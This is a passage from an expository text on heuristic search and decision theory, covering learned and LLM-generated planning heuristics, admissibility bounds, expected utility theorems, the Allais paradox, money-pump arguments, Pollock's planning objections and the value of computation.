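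Large networks are slow to evaluate positions. In DeepMind's 2018 tests, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, which then had a hand-written evaluation, examined 60 million. Stockfish has since adopted a much smaller kind of network, called NNUE, that Yu Nasu designed for the Japanese game shogi. The original chess version has 40,960 yes-or-no inputs for each side, one for every combination of the king's square, another piece's type and colour, and that piece's square (64 × 10 × 64). A move that neither captures a piece nor moves the king switches one input off and another on. The engine can therefore update the first and largest layer with one subtraction and one addition, which is fast enough for a deep alpha–beta search. Stockfish's developers train the network largely on positions that a search or a bigger network has already scored, mixed with game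 results, a method similar to Samuel's.

### Learned heuristics for puzzles and planning

When one agent acts alone and the goal is fixed, the learner tries to approximate h\*. The recursion that defines h\* also gives an update rule. For each action, the program adds the action's cost to its current estimate for the next state, then moves h(n) towards the smallest total. DeepCubeA (Agostinelli and colleagues, 2019) trained a network this way on Rubik's Cubes that it scrambled from the solved state. It then used the network as the heuristic in a form of weighted A\*, which solved every test cube and found a shortest solution for 60.3 per cent of them.

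Unlike a Rubik's Cube, planning tasks can have different numbers of objects, so a network with a fixed number of inputs can't handle them all. One solution is to represent the state and the goal as a graph of objects and facts. The Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm gives each node a colour, then repeatedly replaces it with a new colour that depends on the neighbours' colours. Counting how many times each colour appears gives a list of features for a graph of any size, and ordinary regression on solved tasks turns these features into a cost estimate.

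Heuristics learned by neural networks are usually not admissible. Standard training minimises squared error, which penalises an estimate of 12 for a true cost of 10 as much as an estimate of 8. The network can therefore overestimate about as often as it underestimates. Admissibility must also hold in every state, and a network that never overestimates on a million test states can still overestimate on another.

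Squared error is a poor guide to search effort too. A\* only compares states with one another, so adding 5 to every estimate, including the goal's, leaves the order of expansion unchanged but raises the squared error of a perfect heuristic from 0 to 25. In *A Differentiable Loss Function for Learning Heuristics in A\**, Chrestien, Komenda and colleagues (2022) replaced squared error with an upper bound on the number of unnecessary expansions. This roughly halved the number of expanded states in maze problems such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

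### Attempts to restore a bound

A designer can penalise overestimates more heavily than underestimates. In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) use a network that assigns a probability to each possible whole-number value of the heuristic. The usual training loss depends only on the probability assigned to the true value. Their loss also gives partial credit for probability assigned to lower values, but none for higher ones.

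They tested it by compressing tables like Korf's for Rubik's Cube. On the corner table, a 1.9-megabyte network kept the full average estimate of 8.76, while a conventionally compressed table of the same size averaged 6.84. The network overestimated 3 entries in 10 million, compared with 2 in 1,000 for a network trained with the usual loss. On a table for seven edge pieces, the average estimate fell from 8.51 to 7.45, and 2 entries in 100,000 were still too high.

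The paper describes the corner heuristic as fully admissible, but an error rate of 3 in 10 million means that about 26 of the table's 88 million entries are overestimates. Most of these errors would do no harm, because a scrambled cube usually needs many more moves than its corners alone, but they still invalidate the proof that A\* returns a shortest solution. The full table exists, so a program could check every entry and store the exceptions separately. A network that learns from a small sample of a huge space can't be repaired this way.

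Futuhi and Sturtevant also sharpen the earlier bound of C\* + Δ for a heuristic that overestimates by at most Δ. If A\* reopens states, Δ only has to cover the largest overestimate along one optimal path. This value is normally unknown, so they measure it on N solved problems and show that its average on new problems from the same source exceeds the measured average by at most a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. This bounds the average excess cost, but not the excess cost of any single solution. In its general form, the term also grows with the number of states, so the bound is useless for the whole cube at any realistic N. They also derive bounds that depend mainly on the size of the network.

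*Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) trains a heuristic with an asymmetric loss, then subtracts the largest overestimate found on a set of validation states from every prediction. If the goal's estimate stays at 0 and no other estimate falls below 0, the subtraction doesn't change the order in which A\* ranks unfinished paths and only makes A\* search longer before accepting a goal. The corrected heuristic can still overestimate for states outside the validation set.

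### Heuristics that language models write

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write a Python heuristic for each planning *domain*, a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. The prompt contained the domain's formal description, its smallest and largest training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains, some of the planner's code, a checklist of common mistakes and a note that the heuristic didn't have to be admissible.

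They sent the same prompt 25 times for each domain. They then ran a greedy search with each of the 25 programs on the training tasks, allowing five minutes per task, and kept the program that solved the most, using speed to break ties. Generating the 25 programs for a domain cost about 77 cents with DeepSeek R1, the strongest model they tested. Of R1's programs, 8.5 per cent crashed on every training task.

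The test used eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition, with 90 tasks each and a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes per task. The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, training tasks had at most 29 blocks and test tasks had up to 488. The table shows the number of tasks solved. The first three columns use the same slow Python planner, and the last two use a fast planner in C++.

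| Domain | Blind heuristic | h-FF | R1's heuristic | h-add (C++) | Graph features (C++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 6 | 24 | 66 | 44 | 72 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 31 |
| Floortile | 1 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Miconic | 30 | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 12 | 28 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
| Sokoban | 24 | 31 | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 73 |
| Transport | 8 | 29 | 59 | 51 | 28 |
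| Total (of 720) | 120 | 243 | 373 | 324 | 371 |

Part of R1's lead over h-FF comes from the slow planner, since the C++ version of h-FF solved 295 tasks. But R1's heuristics, despite running in Python, also beat h-add, the best of the six standard heuristics in C++. The other models' heuristics solved fewer tasks than R1's. Those from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 305, and those from a small distilled version of R1 solved 214, fewer than h-FF.

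The Spanner domain accounts for 40 of the 49 tasks that separate R1's heuristics from h-add. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and each spanner works only once. Under the delete relaxation, a spanner stays usable after use, so h-FF does not detect when the worker walks past a spanner he will need. R1's program assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds 1,000,000 to the estimate for every nut left without one.

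The result was reversed in Floortile, where h-FF solved 10 tasks and R1's heuristic only 4. Robots paint floor tiles and can't drive onto a painted one, so they can cut themselves off from tiles that still need paint. The delete relaxation detects some of these dead ends, because a painted tile never becomes clear again even when deletions are ignored. This is probably part of the reason h-FF solved more tasks.

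R1's Blocksworld program is cruder than one would expect from its results. For each block in the wrong place, it adds 2, plus 2 for every block above it. This can count the same move twice. Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have both A and B on the table. The program counts the removal of A twice, adding 2 for A and 4 for B, for a total of 6, when four actions are enough (pick up A, put it down, pick up B, put it down).

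Every plan found with these heuristics is still valid, because the planner itself generates successors from the action descriptions and applies the goal test. The heuristic only affects which state the planner expands next, though a bad one can make it run out of time. R1's Spanner program, for example, looks for a worker called "bob", the name used in the training tasks, and returns infinity if it can't find him. With a worker called Alice, the estimates would be useless, but any plan the planner found would still work.

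### Writing a heuristic for one task or for all domains

In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) generate new heuristics each time they solve a task, and count the generation time towards the task's ten-minute limit. Their tasks involve numeric quantities. A person first translates the problem into Rust code, which can also represent problems that standard planning languages can't easily express, such as a version of Pacman with predictable ghosts.

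Their best set-up let GPT-4.1 write up to ten heuristics per task and gave each a tenth of the time. It solved 247 of 360 competition tasks, while the best single standard heuristic solved 217. A combination of six standard heuristics solved 295, but its designers had chosen those six based on their results on the same tasks.

Adding the particular task's starting state and goal to the prompt reduced the total number of solved tasks from 247 to 225, although one would expect this information to improve the heuristic. The share of programs that failed to compile rose from 30 to 43 per cent, which explains some of the loss. The effect varied a lot by domain, with one rising from 4 solved tasks to 14 and another falling from 20 to 3. Tuisov and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 was too weak to use the extra information and that a stronger model might benefit from it.

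*LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) describes a search for a single heuristic that works in every domain. Language models repeatedly rewrote C++ programs, and an evolutionary search kept the ones that solved more training tasks or solved them faster. The best heuristic solved 368 of 720 test tasks, against 352 for h-add. That gap may overstate its advantage, because Gestrin and Seipp ran the search many times and chose this heuristic by its performance on the test tasks. The heuristic is also a variant of h-FF with extra penalties, and the models apparently reproduced h-FF from memory. The standard heuristics did better in these tests than in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, so the two papers' totals aren't comparable.

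### Adding a proof

A greedy planner can use these heuristics, but A\* can no longer guarantee an optimal plan with them. Testing can expose some faults, and *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) uses counterexamples from training tasks to repair a model's programs, but the repaired programs may still fail on new tasks. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) has the model choose only which parts of a state to keep in a pattern database, so the resulting heuristic is admissible whatever the model chooses.

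*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write any heuristic, provided that it also writes a proof that the heuristic is consistent, and therefore admissible. Both the heuristic and the proof are written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Because a heuristic that always returns 0 would pass this check, the system also requires the heuristic to match Scorpion on the number of training tasks solved and to beat it on expansions.

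The heuristic for Miconic, in which a lift delivers passengers, shows what such a proof involves. Let W be the number of passengers still waiting, R the number in the lift, and F the number of different floors, other than the current one, where someone has to get in or out. Then

h = 2W + R + F.

Each waiting passenger must get in and out, and each passenger in the lift must get out. A move reaches at most one new floor, so it reduces F by at most 1. Boarding or leaving reduces 2W + R by exactly 1 and doesn't reduce F, because it happens at the current floor. So no action lowers h by more than 1, as consistency requires. If the lift is at floor 1 and two passengers are waiting, one to go from floor 2 to floor 5 and the other from 5 to 2, then h = 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The true cost is 7, because the lift has to visit one of those floors twice.

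GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic and a valid proof for each of the thirteen domains in the test, taking about 70 minutes and $17 per domain on average. Given five minutes per task, A\* using these heuristics found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion. The Spanner domain again contributed most of the gain, but without it the generated heuristics still led by 209 to 191. Three of the thirteen domains were new and unpublished, so the model can't have learned them from public data. In those domains, the totals were 67 of 270 tasks for the generated heuristics and 51 for Scorpion.

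A proof may depend on assumptions about the tasks, such as each block having at most one block on top of it. The planner checks these assumptions before it starts and rejects any task that violates them. It rejected 3 of the 1,170 test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved.

### Planning without search

Language models can also write a complete plan directly. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in the same eight domains and gave the models the formal descriptions but no tools. In a revised version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best classical planner 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 20, and GPT-3.5 none.

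To test how much the models relied on familiar words, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini often recognised four of the domains from their structure, so memory may have helped it in those. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total.

This method does not guarantee that a plan is valid, so a separate program has to check each plan and reject the invalid ones. The models also need far more computing power than a classical planner on a single processor core, and they do not guarantee the shortest plan.

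### What these methods start with

All of these methods start with a model of what actions do. Programmers gave TD-Gammon and AlphaZero the rules of their games, and DeepCubeA the moves of the cube. The planning systems receive formal action descriptions. Tuisov and colleagues note that specifying the problem is the only step of their process that still requires a person. Even competition files can contain mistakes. LeanPlan's checks found a Floortile training task that listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, which allowed a second robot to drive onto it.

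These methods also need a signal of success, such as the result of a game, a solved cube or a goal test. Corrêa and colleagues scored their heuristics by the number of training tasks solved, and then by speed, so long plans did not lower a heuristic's score. In Miconic, R1's heuristic solved all 90 test tasks, but its plans became longer than h-FF's as the tasks grew, and some reached 1,500 steps.

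## Choosing by expected utility

Most of the programs described so far could predict exactly what each action would do, but a driver usually can't. Decision analysis is a way to choose among a few options when their results are uncertain.

### The steps of a decision analysis

An analyst works through six steps:

1. List the options.
2. For each option, list the events that could follow and the outcomes they lead to. A *decision tree* sets these out in order of time, with a branch for each option at every decision and a branch for each event at every point of chance.
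3. Give each event a probability, given everything that comes before it in the tree.
4. Give each outcome a utility.
5. *Roll back* the tree. Starting from the outcomes, replace each point of chance with the probability-weighted average of its branches, and each decision with the value of its best branch.
6. Check how sensitive the result is, by changing the numbers and seeing whether the recommended option changes.

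Rollback works like minimax, except that it takes an average where minimax would take the opponent's minimum. Henrion and colleagues describe the strategy as divide and conquer. The analyst replaces one hard judgement, about which option is best, with several easier ones about how likely particular events are and how good particular outcomes would be.

Suppose route X always takes 30 minutes. Route Y is clear with probability 0.8 and then takes 20 minutes; otherwise it is jammed and takes 60 minutes.

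| Route | Minutes if Y is clear (0.8) | Minutes if Y is jammed (0.2) | Expected minutes | Chance of arriving within 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Y | 20 | 60 | 28 | 0.8 |

A driver who wants to minimise expected minutes should take Y. Another driver, with the same map and forecast, has a flight that closes in 45 minutes and cares only about arriving in time. This driver's utility is 1 for arriving in time and 0 for arriving late, so they should take X. A later section covers deadlines as objectives.

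For the first driver, a small change in the forecast could reverse the recommendation. If p is the probability that Y is clear, Y takes 60 − 40p minutes on average, which is below 30 only when p is above 0.75. An analyst who guessed 0.8 should therefore recheck that estimate. The length of the jam matters less, since at p = 0.8 Y is faster on average unless the trip takes more than 70 minutes in a jam. For the second driver, X is best at every p below 1, so there is no point in improving the forecast. Henrion and colleagues recommend applying the same test to any extra detail in a model, by asking whether it is likely to change the recommended decision.

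### What advance knowledge is worth

Suppose the driver can find out whether Y is clear before setting out. In the tree, the point of chance now comes before the decision. The driver takes Y if it is clear and X if it isn't, for an average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 minutes. The best average without this knowledge was 28 minutes, so the knowledge saves 6 minutes on average, and the driver should be willing to wait up to 6 minutes for it. The knowledge is worth nothing to the driver with the deadline, who can take X and arrive in time whatever the traffic on Y.

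Less reliable reports are worth less. If a traffic report is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the road is clear or jammed, following it gives an average journey of 23.4 minutes, a saving of 4.6 minutes. If it is right only 55 per cent of the time, it saves nothing, because Y would still be clear with probability 0.77 even after a report of a jam, and the driver would take Y anyway.

A free report can't make the expected result worse. Let e be a possible report and EU(a | e) the expected utility of action a after hearing it. Then

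Σ p(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ p(e) · EU(a | e) = maxₐ EU(a),

because someone who hears the report can always ignore it and act as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits I. J. Good (1967) with making this result prominent, and notes that it depends on revising probabilities in the standard way, by conditioning on what one has learned.

### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

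Averaging is easier to justify for a daily commute than for a decision that someone makes once. It also doesn't explain where the utilities come from, and a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst doesn't supply them. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Here are two sets of utilities for the walker:

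| | Wet | Dry, carrying umbrella | Dry, hands free | EU of taking it | EU of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Second set | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

Both sets of numbers put the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella is better under the first and leaving it is better under the second. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the numbers as well as their order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave these sizes a meaning in 1944 by considering preferences between lotteries as well as between outcomes.

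### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Write A ≽ B if a person likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B if he is indifferent between them. Write pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C can themselves be lotteries. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
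- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.
- *Independence*: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two lotteries, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the person prefers. If his preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that he always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u.

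The proof builds u from the person's choices. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. By completeness and transitivity, there is a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. If the person is indifferent between b and w, every outcome gets the same utility. Otherwise the proof goes as follows.

1. Between two lotteries whose only prizes are b and w, he prefers the one with the higher chance of b. This follows from independence, because the two lotteries differ only in a slice of probability that gives b in one and w in the other.
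2. For each outcome o, continuity provides a chance of b at which the lottery between b and w is exactly as good as having o for certain. By step 1 there is only one such chance. Call it u(o).
3. Take any lottery that gives outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ. By independence, we can replace each oᵢ with its matching lottery between b and w, and he will like the result just as much. The only prizes are now b and w, and the total chance of b is Σ pᵢu(oᵢ).
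4. By step 1, he prefers whichever lottery has the larger total, and this total is the expected utility.

Step 3 also assumes that he doesn't care whether chance operates in one stage or two. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Computer-checked versions of the theorem exist in at least two systems. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) present one in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, and Li (2025) presents another, written in Lean, in *From Axioms to Algorithms*.

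In the route example, b is a 20-minute trip, w is a 60-minute trip, and route Y is a lottery with a 0.8 chance of b. The choice depends only on u(30), the utility of a 30-minute trip, and X is better if u(30) is above 0.8. For the driver who minimises expected minutes, u(30) is 0.75, because 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30, so Y is better. For the driver with the deadline, u(30) is 1, so X is better.

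Both drivers satisfy the axioms, and so would a third who hoped to miss the flight. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes produces preferences that satisfy them. So the theorem guarantees that a consistent person has a utility function, but it doesn't determine which one. It also doesn't imply that he calculates expected utilities, only that he chooses as if he did. Finding his u(30) requires asking him or watching what he chooses, which a later section covers.

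### What the numbers mean

The proof fixed the utilities of b and w at 1 and 0, but any two numbers would work as long as b's is larger. If u represents a person's preferences, so does cu + d for any constants c and d with c > 0, and no other function does. The time-minimising driver's utilities for 20, 30 and 60 minutes could be 1, 0.75 and 0, or −20, −30 and −60. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on temperature scales. It makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another, because moving the zero point changes the ratio. But comparing gaps is meaningful, because the gap between 30 and 60 minutes is three times the gap between 20 and 30 on either scale.

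For the same reason, two people's utilities can't be compared without further assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a choice of holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Two people may both rank Cardiff first, and both value Bangkok the same as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. One of them could still be delighted to go to Cardiff, while the other sees it as the least bad of three poor options.

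Utilities also represent attitudes to risk. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper could not. Suppose that utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that each extra ducat matters less as a person gets richer. A man should then buy the ticket if the product of his two possible final amounts of wealth is greater than the square of his current wealth. A man with 100,000 ducats should buy it, because 111,000 × 91,000 is greater than 100,000², but a man with 20,000 ducats should refuse, because 31,000 × 11,000 is less than 20,000².

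### Probabilities that come from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, but a driver choosing a route isn't given the probability of a traffic jam. Leonard Savage (1954) showed how to derive probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. In his theory, a person ranks *acts*, each of which gives an outcome for every possible state of the world. For example, taking route Y is an act that gives a travel time of 20 minutes if the road is clear and 60 if it is jammed.

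We can then infer someone's beliefs from the bets he chooses. Suppose a driver can bet either that Y is clear or that a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red, and both bets have the same prize. If he prefers the bet on Y when fewer than 80 balls are red and the bet on the urn when more than 80 are, his probability that Y is clear must be 0.8.

Savage's first axiom is that a person's preferences between acts are complete and transitive. The second, the *sure-thing principle*, plays the role of the independence axiom. It says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome doesn't change which act he prefers. The third is that he ranks outcomes the same way in every state, and the fourth is that the size of a prize doesn't affect which event he would rather bet on. The fifth is that he is not indifferent between all acts. The sixth is that, for any strict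 preference between two acts, the states can be divided into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them doesn't reverse the preference. Given all six, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point, for which he always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

Savage's third axiom fails if the description of an outcome leaves out something that matters. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be described as "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that provides lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension in the theory, because describing outcomes more carefully creates more of these impossible acts.

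The sure-thing principle also applies only if the choice of act doesn't affect the state. It would mislead a smoker who divided the states by how long he would live, because smoking affects that. The opposite mistake is to treat a correlation as an influence. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, discusses an example of Robert Stalnaker's in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Suppose that smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100, and that 30 per cent of smokers and 5 per cent of non-smokers get cancer, entirely because of the gene. If p(o | a) is an ordinary conditional probability, smoking has an expected utility of 1 − 30 = −29 and abstaining has −5. But abstaining can't remove the gene, so a person's chance of cancer is the same either way, and smoking is better by 1. *Causal decision theory*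 therefore judges an action only by its effects.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In this version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

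Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is certain. They also prefer L3 to L4, because they are likely to win nothing in either case and L3 has the bigger prize. No utility function fits both preferences. With u($0) set to 0, the first requires 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse. The two pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in a pair have the same prize, and by independence that prize shouldn't affect the choice between them.

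The people who make these choices may be wrong. Savage made the same choices when he first saw the problem. He then listed the prizes by ticket number, reversed one of his preferences and decided that he had corrected an error.

Another reply is that the table misdescribes the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. If the $0 in L1 includes this regret, it is a different outcome from the $0 in L3, and the contradiction disappears. This reply is plausible in the Allais case, but redescribing outcomes in this way could excuse any violation of any axiom. Defenders of expected utility must therefore limit which differences between outcomes count if they want to keep it as a test of rationality.

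Lara Buchak (2013) keeps the outcomes and changes the rule. Her formula starts with the utility of the worst prize and adds each increase in utility from one prize to the next better one, multiplied by r(q), where q is the chance of getting at least the better prize. This is ordinary expected utility if r(q) = q, but for a cautious person r(q) is smaller than q. With r(q) = q^1.25 and utility equal to dollars, L1 scores 2,395 and L2 scores 2,400, while L3 scores 625 and L4 scores 623, which matches the usual choices of L2 over L1 and L3 over L4. Her axioms are essentially Savage's with a weaker version of the sure-thing principle.

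### Sure-loss arguments

Defenders of the axioms often reply that anyone who violates them can lose by acting on his own preferences. The simplest case is a *money pump* against cyclic preferences. Suppose someone comparing cars prefers B to A because it is faster, C to B because it is safer, and A to C because it looks better. If he owns A, he will swap it for B, then swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. He now has the car he started with and less money, and the seller can offer him the same trades again.

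Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump argument covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C also violates transitivity, and the argument doesn't apply to them. Johan Gustafsson extended it to such cases in 2010 by replacing the options with lotteries, but his version requires a further principle about dominance.

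The Allais choices lead to a different kind of loss. Suppose the person first learns whether his ticket is among numbers 35 to 100. If it isn't, he chooses between $2,400 for certain and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, and this choice is the same in both problems. Taking the $2,400 means abandoning his plan to follow L3, and taking the gamble means abandoning his plan to follow L2. In one of the two problems he can therefore foresee departing from the plan he now prefers, and he would pay a dollar to have the choice made for him in advance. He ends up a dollar worse off than if he had just carried out the plan. He might also pay not to learn about the ticket, whereas free information never harms someone who maximises expected utility.

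All these arguments depend on how the person handles a series of choices. Someone who sees all the car swaps coming can refuse the first one. In the Allais case he can be *resolute*, meaning he follows the original plan even when he would now prefer to depart from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences seems to contradict the notion of a preference, and that if keeping to a plan matters to someone, the description of the outcomes should include it. Buchak accepts that a rational person may sometimes pay to avoid information.

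In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson answers the standard objections and concludes that there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Continuity also has the most familiar counterexample, since many people say they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10. But most of them would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, and so accept a small risk of death.

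*Dutch book* arguments construct a set of bets that is certain to lose money. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that these arguments show at most that a person's degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability. They place no constraint on the person's preferences.

### Preferences with gaps

People can violate completeness more easily than any other axiom without feeling any pull to change their minds. A charity director may be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. She is not necessarily indifferent. If she were, a slight improvement to the literacy programme would make her prefer it, but she may still be unable to say which is better.

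There is a sure-loss argument here too. Suppose a traveller can't rank a week in the mountains, with or without breakfast, against a week by the sea, but prefers the mountains with breakfast to the mountains without. If he is willing to swap any two options that he can't rank, he might give up the mountains with breakfast for the sea, and then the sea for the mountains without breakfast, losing the breakfast and gaining nothing. He can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one he has already given up. His choices then depend on what he has given up as well as on what is available, and people disagree about whether that is irrational.

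A set of utility functions can represent preferences with gaps. If a driver's u(30) could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9, X is best under some functions in the set and Y under others, so either choice is permissible. A third route that always took 35 minutes would still be ruled out if all the functions favour shorter trips. Many decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the person could fill in the gaps without violating the other axioms.

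Beliefs can also be incomplete. If the driver can say only that the probability of a clear road is between 0.7 and 0.9, the expected time on Y is between 24 and 32 minutes. One cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which is X. Critics consider this rule too cautious because it ignores how good Y might be.

### Whether there is a best plan

So far the options have been on a short list, but a robot makes many decisions that affect one another, so it has to choose between plans. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that it can't simply look for the plan with the highest expected utility, because outside small artificial problems there usually isn't one.

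In his main example, an office robot must deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering to office 1 is worth 10, and delivering to office 2 is worth 8. If recharging the battery is worth 5, then delivering to office 2 and recharging is worth 13, which is more than delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and recharging is worth 15, but adding another errand to the office 2 plan can raise its value above that. So if a robot may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, it can never adopt any.

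Pollock argues that forbidding plans that join unrelated tasks, though it seems natural, could rule out the best plan. In his example, a truck can carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver together, but the load might break its springs. The best plan may be to make two trips, which joins two separate deliveries.

The usual reply is to compare whole *policies*, which prescribe an action for every situation the agent could meet during the rest of its existence. Nobody can extend a policy by adding an errand, because it already covers every situation. If there are finitely many policies, one of them has the highest expected utility. Pollock grants that this comparison seems plausible but objects that no real agent could carry it out. An agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no properties of its surroundings would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than his estimate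 of the number of particles in the universe.

This objection is about finding the best policy, whereas the original one was about whether a best plan exists. An example of Pollock's shows that one can hold without the other. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that costs $2 to push, and removing a block earns $100. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy. A push always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. The robot has 300 turns to push a button and can pay $1 between turns to look at the table. Pollock calculates that a complete policy would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge, yet people quickly see that they should push each button once and never look.

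With 300 turns and 300 untried blocks, the best policy is to push each block once. A first push removes a block with probability 0.55 and so gains $53 on average. A second push gains at most $8, because a block that survived the first push must be greasy. We can identify the best policy here without writing out any of the others, but most real problems don't have such a convenient structure.

Using state values is a less demanding form of the same reply. The value of delivering to office 1 should include the expected utility of whatever the robot does afterwards. If it can recharge after either delivery, the comparison is 15 against 13, and the errand no longer changes the ranking. But the robot has to know or estimate the expected utility of continuing from each state.

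Pollock proposes that an agent should instead keep a *master plan*, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The agent considers changes that may add some plans and delete others, and makes a change whenever it raises the master plan's expected value. The office robot could start with the delivery to office 2, add recharging for a gain of 5, and later switch to office 1 for a gain of 2. The truck could replace its single trip with two trips in a single change. The agent still compares master plans by expected utility, but it no longer looks for the best one. When it has to act, it follows the best master plan it has found, with no guarantee of how much better another might have been.

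## Deciding what to compute and when to stop

Pollock's agent acts on the best master plan it has found so far, and it can often choose when to stop improving the plan. A chess player with an hour on the clock can likewise move now or think for another minute, and if she thinks, she has to pick a move to think about. Decision theory applies to these choices too, because thinking is an action that uses up time and has an uncertain result.

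### The value of a computation

Suppose a program knows that move A is worth 0.6. It estimates move B at 0.5, and a further search will show that B is worth either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chance. Without the search, the program plays A and gets 0.6. With the search, it plays B half the time, for 0.7, and A the other half, for 0.6, which averages 0.65. The search is worth 0.05, before subtracting for the time it takes. If the search could only show that B is worth 0.45 or 0.55, the program would play A either way, and the search would be worth nothing.

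I. J. Good proposed controlling chess search in this way in 1968. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea into a general method, which they set out in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. Let mₐ be the current estimate of the utility of action a, and m′ₐ the estimate after a computation c. The *value of the computation* is

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ m′ₐ] − maxₐ mₐ − (cost of the time taken).

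Apart from the cost, this is the value of information from the previous section, with a search in place of the traffic report. The program keeps running the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Liu (1999), summarizing part of the book in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, lists the assumption that the cost of a computation depends only on how long it takes, not on the action that follows. The assumption fails if the fast road fills with traffic while the driver thinks, because the delay makes that route worse and leaves the other unchanged.

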